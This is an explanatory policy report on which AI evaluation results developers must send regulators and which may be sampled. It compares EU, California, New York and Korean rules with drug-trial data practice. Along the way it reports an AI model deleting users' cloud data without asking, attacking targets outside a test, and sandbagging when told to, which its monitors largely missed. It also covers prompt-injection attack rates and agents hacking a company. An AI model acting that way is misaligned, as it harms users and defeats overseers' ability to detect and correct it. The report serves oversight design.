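# Which AI model evaluations developers must report to regulators and which may be sampled

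## What the regulator has to decide

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and after they release it. Governments have begun to require some of the results. A regulator, meaning any public body that supervises these companies, such as the European AI Office, has to choose which results to examine, because one release produces far more test output than its staff can read. The developer also has a stake in how the results look. The regulator therefore needs to set rules in advance for what a developer must always send, what it must send when something changes, what it need only store, and what the regulator will sample.

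### What an evaluation is and what it leaves behind

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. Developers publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on September 3, 2026, has examples of all three kinds of test.

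OpenAI tested capability with 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements about it, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six human virologists had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score an expert needs to rank in the top fifth, and Astra scored 55.78%.

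OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past sessions. Astra wrote the next turn of each task with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the outcome for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 times for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

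To test safeguards, the security company Gray Swan attacked the model with 1,810 prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, meant to make it serve the attacker's purposes. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the same areas, with tests of safeguards, evaluations for dangerous capabilities and an assessment of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

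Every evaluation produces an *evaluation record*, which consists of the result, method, settings, model version and transcripts. A *transcript* is the full text of one test run: the input, the model's output and any actions it took.

A test result means little without the rest of the record. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for a capability test. Evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for the harmful actions, and try to get the model to perform them. If it can, they hold back the release or take some other precaution. A low score is reassuring only if performance on the stand-in tasks tracks performance on the dangerous ones and the evaluators elicited the model's full capabilities.

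Two results for Astra show how much an evaluation can depend on its scoring and instructions. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability, the score rose to 90%. In a simulated hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A regulator who received either figure without the wording of the instructions would misjudge the model.

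In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a checklist of what readers need to interpret a model's result on a chemical or biological test. It includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities, and the number of runs. They wrote it because published reports often left out such basic details.

### Four treatments, often for one evaluation

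The regulator can treat any piece of an evaluation record in one of four ways. The table applies them to the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks.

| Treatment | What the developer does | Example from the coding simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Always reported | Sends it every time, unprompted | The number of flags at each grade, the model version and a short account of the method |
| Reported on a trigger | Tests again, reports again, or both, when a stated change or event occurs | New figures after further training or access to new tools |
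| Kept for request | Stores it and hands it over if the regulator asks | The full method, including the grading instructions and the code of the simulator |
| Sampled | Sends or opens only a part, which a stated rule selects, preferably at random | Some hundreds of the transcripts |

The regulator has to decide separately for each part of an evaluation record whether developers must report it or whether it may be sampled. For example, the coding simulation's result, method and transcripts call for different handling. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice already splits records along these lines.

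The regulator may need to split even the transcripts of a single test into those the developer must always report and those that may be sampled. If the regulator drew 500 of the 54,218 transcripts at random, it would miss all 34 severe cases nearly three times out of four. The sensible course is to have the developer always report those 34 and to sample the rest at random to check whether the monitor overlooked anything.

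### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The regulator has to decide which tests the developer must run, which results the developer must send, and which records the regulator will inspect. A proposal to "sample" the virology test could concern any of these decisions. The developer might run only 50 of the 322 questions. It might run all 322 on every model but send the scores for only some models. Or it might run everything and send every score, and the regulator would read 30 of the transcripts.

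Sampling is mainly suited to inspecting transcripts. Reading fewer of them saves the regulator a great deal of labour and leaves the evidence intact for anyone with a reason to look further. Running fewer questions saves the developer some computing but makes the score less certain. Reporting fewer scores saves almost nothing, since each score is a single line, and it means a bad result can go unreported.

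A rule that requires developers to report test results needs a companion rule that requires them to test. Without one, a developer that runs no tests has nothing to report, and the reporting rule rewards the companies that test least. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warned that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If the regulator requires testing but not reporting, it will know that tests took place but not how they went.

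### Why the regulator cannot simply take everything

The simplest rule, requiring developers to send every record in full, would produce more records than a regulator could read. At five minutes per transcript, the 54,218 runs of the coding simulation would occupy one reader for more than two and a half years, and that is one test among dozens. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with three days to test Astra, ran 30,000 trials in one of its six test environments.

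An AI model could do much of the reading, and OpenAI already relies on automated monitors to grade its own tests. But those monitors are known to miss things. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately underperform in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitoring caught almost none of it. The company concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A regulator can cover more transcripts by using AI, but people still have to choose some and read them.

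Full reporting also takes up the developer's time when it has least to spare. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluation teams working under intense pressure on commercial schedules, which already raises the risk of errors. Preparing transcripts for a regulator may well leave these teams less time for testing.

Much of the material is also sensitive. The coding simulation starts from OpenAI employees' own conversations and restored workspaces, so its transcripts probably contain the company's internal code. Correct answers in the virology transcripts are working advice on handling viruses. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This works only if the recipient can keep the details secret, and every additional copy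 is another that could be stolen.

Staffing also limits how much a regulator can review. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They described the existing staff as exceptional but few, and constantly occupied with urgent deadlines. If an office in that position receives everything, it will read only some of it, and not necessarily the most important parts.

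### Why the developer cannot choose

If the regulator cannot take everything, someone has to choose what it receives, and the developer knows the material best. Left to themselves, developers have kept that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework half marks for sharing evaluation results. The company said it aims to share relevant information with government when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but it kept discretion over what that information would include.

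Discretion of this kind has a poor record in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. In AI the distortion can be subtler. A developer may report only tests of the model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody bypasses them.

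Developers do publish bad news. OpenAI's card for Astra includes the hacking exercise, the failure to catch deliberate underperformance and a general decline in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. But a reader cannot tell from even a candid document what it leaves out. Some choices are also hard to judge from outside even when the developer announces them. Astra exceeded the warning line on three of four tests of whether it could help a novice with known biological threats, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may have become too easy to tell models apart. That may well be right, but it would also remove two tests that the model fails, so a regulator should want to see OpenAI's reasoning and the replacement tests.

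### Reports that go out of date

A report can be accurate when the developer files it and misleading some months later, because a model's behaviour can change after release. Developers give models further training, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, sometimes without announcing it. OpenAI notes that the figures it now gives for its earlier models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. The products built on a model can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card 26 days after release to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A test result strictly applies only to one *snapshot*, a fixed and identifiable version of a model, under the conditions of the test, but the public and often the regulator know only the product name. The regulator therefore needs triggers for further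 reports as well as a first report.

### An early proposal for reporting to government

Kolt and colleagues made one of the first detailed attempts to say what developers should tell governments. The ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They wrote in 2024, when an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of adversarial tests, but did not specify what the reports had to contain. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

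They proposed mainly to sort information by who may see it. Details of development and deployment, such as training data, computing resources and planned training runs, would go only to government. Information about safeguards and about risks and harms, including safety evaluation results, would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, so that none could benefit from rivals' disclosures without sharing their own. A developer might send findings about dangerous capabilities to only some government agencies.

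Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that their categories overlap. In their biology examples, an evaluation of a model's laboratory know-how falls under development, which only the government may see. An evaluation of whether the model can give dual-use biological information, meaning information with both peaceful and harmful uses, falls under risks, which rival companies may also see. The 322 virology questions could go in either category.

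The paper describes two routes to adoption. Under the voluntary route, developers would commit together in advance, perhaps paying a deposit that they would get back if they took part in good faith. Under the regulatory route, the law would shield developers from liability arising from what they disclosed, penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and fund agencies to understand the reports. The funding was a response to the concern that recipients might be unable to protect or analyse what they received.

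They did not decide whether developers should report a set number of days before release or whenever a model crossed some threshold of capability or risk. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers enter each qualifying model in a national register before release, with the methods and results of its evaluations, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addressed models that developers use inside their own companies to automate AI research, a case that registration at release does not cover.

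Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report the results of safety evaluations before and after release, together with the underlying code and data. For Astra's coding simulation, that would mean reporting tens of thousands of employee conversations and the accompanying workspaces.

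## What AI laws require developers to report today

No AI law in force requires developers to routinely send a government the code and data behind their evaluations, which is what Kolt and colleagues wanted them to do. The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers to keep evaluation results on file, and developers that sign a voluntary code also send the regulator a report when they release a model, with a few transcripts from each relevant test. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. New York will do the same from January 2027. Under US federal policy, reporting is voluntary.

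### The text of the AI Act

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market a *provider*. *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they tested each model and "the results of its evaluation". They must keep the document up to date for the purpose of "providing it, upon request, to the AI Office and the ...". The Act by itself therefore requires providers to keep evaluation results on record but to send them only on request.

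*Annex XI* of the Act lists the minimum contents of that document. It adds requirements for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as dangers to public health or security. Providers of these models must include "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", with their criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. They must also describe any attacks they carried out on the model to test its safeguards. The annex does not mention transcripts.

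*Article 91*, in the same European Commission text, lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand this documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Transcripts could count as additional information, but it is hard for the Commission to specify transcripts of a test it doesn't know about.

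### What signatories of the EU Code send

Article 53 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a formal standard. Providers that do not rely on a code must show that they comply by some other adequate means. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* dates from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and a developer that signs it commits to sending the AI Office a *Model Report* on each such model.

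The report opens with a description of the model and a detailed argument that its risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, signatories then provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each result, they describe the tasks, the scoring and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities. They also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where they can. A separate item calls for comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model's abilities fully drawn out, which makes it harder to report results only for the version that refuses dangerous requests.

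A report of this kind on OpenAI's virology test of Astra would give the score, the human average and the scoring rule. It would also need to explain how OpenAI treated refusals, which made a large difference to another of Astra's biology scores.

Signatories to the Code also give the AI Office "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation, so that it can interpret the results for itself. If particular runs "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk", signatories provide those as well. If the AI Office later asks, they supply "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples. For Astra's coding simulation, the minimum would be five transcripts out of 54,218, which is enough to show what the test looks like but far too few to find rare misbehaviour. OpenAI would also have to provide the 34 runs that the monitor graded as severe if it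 agreed that they materially informed the understanding of a systemic risk.

Signatories attach any available reports from outside evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluator took part, they explain why the Code did not require one. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. The Code also relaxes several duties for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

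### Who decides what is relevant

The duties to send results and samples both depend on the word "relevant", which the Code's glossary does not define. In practice, the signatory decides what is relevant through a series of earlier choices.

A signatory to the Code first identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory also lists other possible risks under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, taking into account information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, and decides which of them are systemic. It then chooses evaluations for each risk. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, and some open-ended testing to look for unexpected results. After these steps, the signatory judges which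 results help to explain the risk.

The virology score would clearly qualify, because biological harm is on the compulsory list. It is less certain that the coding simulation would. Deleting a user's cloud data without asking could be early evidence of a model escaping human control, or it could be an ordinary product fault. A signatory that took the second view could leave out the whole evaluation, including its flags and samples, and still believe it had complied with the Code.

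The AI Office has some means of checking. The Code directs readers to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which counts against narrow readings of "relevant". Signatories must also keep files that cover more than the report does. But they do not have to list the evaluations they judged irrelevant, so the AI Office would need another clue, such as a published system card or an employee's tip, to know there was more to ask for.

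If OpenAI retires the two biological tests it considers too easy, it will have no scores on them to report for its next model. The AI Office could then object only that the remaining tests were no longer state of the art, which is harder to argue than that a score is missing.

### What signatories keep

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to have certain documentation ready for the AI Office "upon request". This includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safeguards and the evaluations conducted under the chapter, "including their results and strategies". Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to show how they reached their main decisions about risk, though they may compile that material when the AI Office requests it.

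A detailed description of an evaluation contains much less than the full record. Measure 10.1 does not list transcripts, and neither it nor Measure 7.3 sets a period for storing them. A signatory that deleted its transcripts after a few months could not answer a later request for more samples, so the power to request samples implies a duty to keep the transcripts. The Code would be clearer if it stated that duty and how long it lasts.

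### When the report arrives

Measure 7.7 of the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market", unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The AI Office does not approve the model, and the Code sets no period for it to read the report before release. The AI Office sees the signatory's general safety framework earlier, because signatories must finalise that framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of finalising it.

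A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may submit the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the evaluation results and the samples. If OpenAI had used this allowance for Astra, released on September 3, 2026, the AI Office could have waited until September 24 for the evidence for that argument. The delay may be a fair concession to teams working under release deadlines, but it leaves the regulator with the least information in the weeks when users are first discovering what a new model can do.

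After release, signatories update the report when they have reason to think its safety argument no longer holds, and send each update within five business days of confirming it.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
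- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved. Signatories then add an analysis of the causes, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. They send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is open and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and they keep the records for at least five years. After harm has occurred, an incident report can therefore describe a model's behaviour more fully than the Model Report does.

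### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when such a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.

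SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Astra's virology results fall within that definition. Its tendency to delete data without permission probably does not, unless OpenAI treats it as a sign that the model could escape control on a much larger scale.

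The law leaves the depth of testing mostly to the company. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. The state can penalise a company for skipping a test that its framework promises, but the law does not list required tests. The framework also sets out how the company decides when a model has changed enough to require a new publication.

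Large developers must also summarise any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside their own companies. They must send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The office must restrict access to the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. Because they are confidential, the summaries could be more candid than a system card, but the statute does not say how long or detailed they must be.

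Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This part applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer might therefore have to report deception that turns up unexpectedly in a coding test, but would not have to report the same behaviour as an incident if it occurred in an experiment built to provoke it. The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid testing for deception. However, it also means that the state will see the most direct evidence of deceptive tendencies only if the company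 chooses to put it in a summary.

SB 53 does not require developers to keep a file for the regulator, as EU signatories do. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must then keep the unredacted text for five years, but this requirement covers only the summary, not the tests behind it. The statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand evaluation records or draw samples. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lawsuit could reveal test records, but the attorney general would first need grounds to suspect that a summary was wrong.

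### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and published "summaries" of assessments and results.

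The amendments dropped a requirement to keep records of model tests. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's account of the earlier version, developers would have had to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a model and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. In an early text of the bill from the New York State Senate, the records had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". That comes close to requiring a usable evaluation record, although it does not mention transcripts. The transparency and reporting sections of the amended law contain no similar requirement.

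In other respects New York is somewhat stricter than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. They must send summaries on internal use every three months or on another schedule "agreed upon by the office", so a company cannot set a slower timetable alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, another law firm's guide, suggests that large developers consider seeking such an agreement. How much the office learns about unreleased models will depend on how readily it agrees.

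The office is a new body within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for it in proportionate shares, which provides some of the funding that Kolt and colleagues thought recipients of safety reports would need. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the office can also make rules that require additional reporting or publication. It could use that power to restore the record-keeping duty or require random transcripts without new legislation. California's statute gives its agency no comparably broad power. Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

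### US federal policy and South Korea

The New York and California laws could lose force if federal law overrides them. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers these two prime targets.

Developers have no binding federal duty to report evaluations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order. It would have required companies training models above 10^26 operations to notify the department each quarter and answer its questions, including on the results of adversarial tests. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have given the federal government a routine way to ask for test results, which the states still lack. An executive order of June 2026 set out only a voluntary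 framework for government access to advanced models before release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require an annual audit, which could cover material that developers choose not to publish, depending on what the auditor is allowed to examine.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to handle safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT. This duty is firmer than California's because companies must routinely send the information to a ministry. But the article refers to the results of risk management in general, so a company could arguably satisfy it with a summary. The article itself does not require transcripts or samples.

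### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European rules through the AI Office. It could then request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is far more than the penalties in California or New York.

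Access to a model lets the Commission repeat a test instead of relying on the developer's account. A regulation that took effect on August 10, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the details. The Commission can ask for access through the ordinary programming interface, or for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure the model runs on. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also have the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, where the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings.

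On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may be its best source on evaluations that a developer left out.

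AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing a news agency). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and added that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

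According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question overlaps with the Model Report, which under Measure 7.5 of the Code should include, for example, information that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Both companies signed the Code in 2025, and OpenAI disclosed such a decline in its public system card for Astra. The Commission still had to ask about a change that its reporting rules were meant to bring to its attention, though it may only have wanted more detail than the reports gave.

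Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger steps, such as running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. Their criticism applies more strongly to the two American states, where the agencies receive summaries and the statutes give them no power to test models themselves.

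The table compares the European and state rules.

| Rule | Always reported or published | When | Kept by the developer | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Evaluation strategies and results, for the AI Office and national authorities on request | Nothing specified |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model Report with all relevant results, to the AI Office; serious incidents | Report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; incidents in 2 to 15 days | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, for 10 years | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation; more on request |
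| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, to the public; summaries on internal use and incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Publication by release; internal use every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Unredacted text of published documents, for five years | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same summaries and incidents, with confidential filings to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Publication by release; internal use every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Unredacted text of published documents, for five years | Nothing, unless the office adds a rule |

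## How drug regulators decide which safety data may be collected selectively

Drug regulators already have rules for a similar problem. Doctors in a large clinical trial can record tens of thousands of side effects, most of them minor and familiar, and collecting them can be expensive for the company. *ICH guideline E19 on a selective approach to safety data collection* (2022) sets out when the company may collect less. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the guideline's final text.

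The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had earlier issued its own guidance. *Determining the Extent of Safety Data Collection Needed* (2016) gives the example of a drug already tested on hundreds of patients, 17% of whom reported headaches, compared with 10% of those on a placebo. Recording headaches in thousands more patients would add considerable expense and refine those figures slightly, without teaching doctors anything important. The FDA also feared that heavy record-keeping discourages companies from running the large, long trials that reveal a drug's long-term effects.

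E19 distinguishes between caring for a patient and collecting data about a drug. If a drug is known to cause low blood sugar, for example, doctors in the trial still measure blood sugar as they would in ordinary practice and note any problems in the patient's medical record. But they do not have to copy the readings onto the case report form, which is used to report data to the company running the trial (the *sponsor*), unless the trial's written plan requires it or the patient has a serious event. E19 also lets the trial perform some routine tests less often or not at all.

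### What doctors still collect from everyone

An *adverse event* is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it. It counts as *serious* if it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Under E19, a trial should generally collect:

- serious adverse events
- other important medical events, such as those that need treatment to prevent a serious outcome
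- medication errors and overdoses
- adverse events that led a patient to stop taking the drug
- exposure during pregnancy or breastfeeding, and its outcome
- adverse events of special interest, which the trial plan names in advance as critical to judging this drug's safety.

The fourth item covers problems that sound minor but that patients or doctors found intolerable. Under the last item, the regulator and sponsor can add anything that concerns them about a particular drug.

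A trial may collect less data on non-serious adverse events, routine laboratory tests, electrocardiograms, scans, physical examinations and vital signs. It may also stop tracking changes in a patient's other medicines after recording what the patient was taking at the start. If a patient has an event that the trial must always record, the sponsor may still need the patient's laboratory results and medical records to explain it.

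Unlike E19's first list, the FDA's 2016 list of data to collect from everyone includes events that led doctors to change the dose, as well as unscheduled visits and accidental injuries, because these may be signs of a serious reaction. But it omits medication errors, exposure during pregnancy and events of special interest. Both lists allow exceptions. E19 allows selective collection even of some items on its first list where local rules permit it and the trial plan justifies it.

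### When a drug's safety is "sufficiently characterised"

A sponsor may use selective collection only if the drug's safety is already "sufficiently characterised". E19 gives 14 factors for judging this, in seven groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Regulatory status | 1. Whether a regulator has approved the drug |
| Mechanism | 2. How well scientists understand the way the drug works, including its unintended effects; 3. What they know about similar drugs |
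| Clinical safety data | 4. How many trial participants have taken it; 5. Whether the trials agree; 6. How closely those trials monitored patients |
| Similarity of the new trial to earlier ones | 7. Dose and frequency; 8. Length of treatment; 9. Form of the product and how patients take it; 10. Type of patient |
| Clinical pharmacology | 11. Interactions with other drugs; 12. How the body breaks the drug down and removes it |
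| Non-clinical data | 13. Toxicology studies |
| Experience after approval | 14. Quantity and quality of safety data from ordinary use |

No single factor justifies selective collection, but the case for it grows stronger as more factors apply. Thanh Hai adds in an FDA presentation, *ICH E19 Guideline A Selective Approach to Safety Data Collection*, that the list is not exhaustive. In practice, selective collection is almost ruled out if the tenth factor does not apply. Under E19, it "would not be feasible" if the new patients are more susceptible to harm than those in earlier trials, for example because they are older or have kidney disease.

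The seriousness of the illness matters too. A side effect that people with late-stage cancer would accept might outweigh the benefit for people with migraine. So a sponsor that knows a drug's safety well in cancer patients may still need full data from migraine patients. E19 does not apply to gene therapies or to trials in rare diseases, where there are so few patients that data from each one are valuable.

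Before the trial starts, the sponsor should get regulators to agree that the drug's safety is well enough understood and to agree on exactly how the sponsor will reduce data collection. Without this agreement, a sponsor might change the rules midway and stop recording a side effect just as it began to look bad. If a trial spans several regions, all of their regulators have to agree. The FDA suggests that sponsors raise the plan at the meeting held after mid-stage (phase 2) trials. According to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Safety Data Collection*, the agency added the section on advance agreement only in the final version of its 2016 guidance. In the United States, however, FDA's *E19 A Selective Approach to Safety Data Collection* (2022) contains only non-binding recommendations.

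### Four ways to collect less

Sponsors can collect less data from every patient. For example, in a trial of an approved drug that counts deaths, heart attacks and strokes, doctors record those events for every patient because they are serious, but can leave out the routine data. This approach reduces data collection the most, but it leaves the sponsor without trial data to answer any later question about minor side effects.

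A sponsor can collect full safety data from chosen subgroups and less from other patients. For example, if earlier trials included few people aged 65 and over, a new trial can collect full data from that age group. This fills a known gap, but the detailed data describe only that group.

A trial may collect full safety data only for an initial period. A vaccine trial might record expected symptoms daily for a week, all other adverse events for about four weeks, and serious events and those of special interest for at least six months. In a trial of a drug to prevent dementia, which could take many years, the sponsor might collect everything for the first year and less after that. This design works well for side effects that appear early but is poorly suited to minor ones that take years to develop.

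Some trials need many thousands of patients to show whether a drug works, far more than they need to measure its common side effects. The sponsor can then collect full safety data from a random subset of patients, either at randomly chosen hospitals, perhaps half of those in each country, or from randomly chosen patients at every hospital. The subset must represent the whole trial, and the trial plan must describe how the sponsor will choose it.

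The FDA's 2016 guidance mentions collecting full data from as few as 10% of patients in a large trial, or from about 1,000 people in trials that often enrol 5,000 to 15,000. It also allows sponsors to collect full data only at larger sites, which may well treat different patients from smaller ones. E19's examples do not include this option.

### What the sponsor gives up

E19 acknowledges several drawbacks of selective collection. The most serious is that nobody can later examine data that doctors never collected. If a concern about blood pressure emerges two years after a trial that measured it only at the start, the trial's data cannot resolve the concern. Transcripts of AI evaluations, by contrast, exist as soon as a test has run, so a developer only has to keep them.

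A new safety concern during a trial may force the sponsor to return to full collection. Hospitals then have to change their forms and procedures partway through, and the data they didn't collect earlier are still missing. The sponsor also cannot pool patients who gave full data with those who did not, because a side effect will look rarer in the group where it was recorded less completely.

### Testing the idea on completed cancer trials

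Much of the evidence for sampling comes from a project that began after a 2008 conference on cancer research. The American Society of Clinical Oncology brought together the FDA, the US National Cancer Institute and industry to ask how much safety data a trial needs when it tests a new use for an approved drug. *Optimizing collection of adverse event data in cancer clinical trials* (Kaiser et al., 2010) reanalysed eight completed trials containing 107,884 adverse events.

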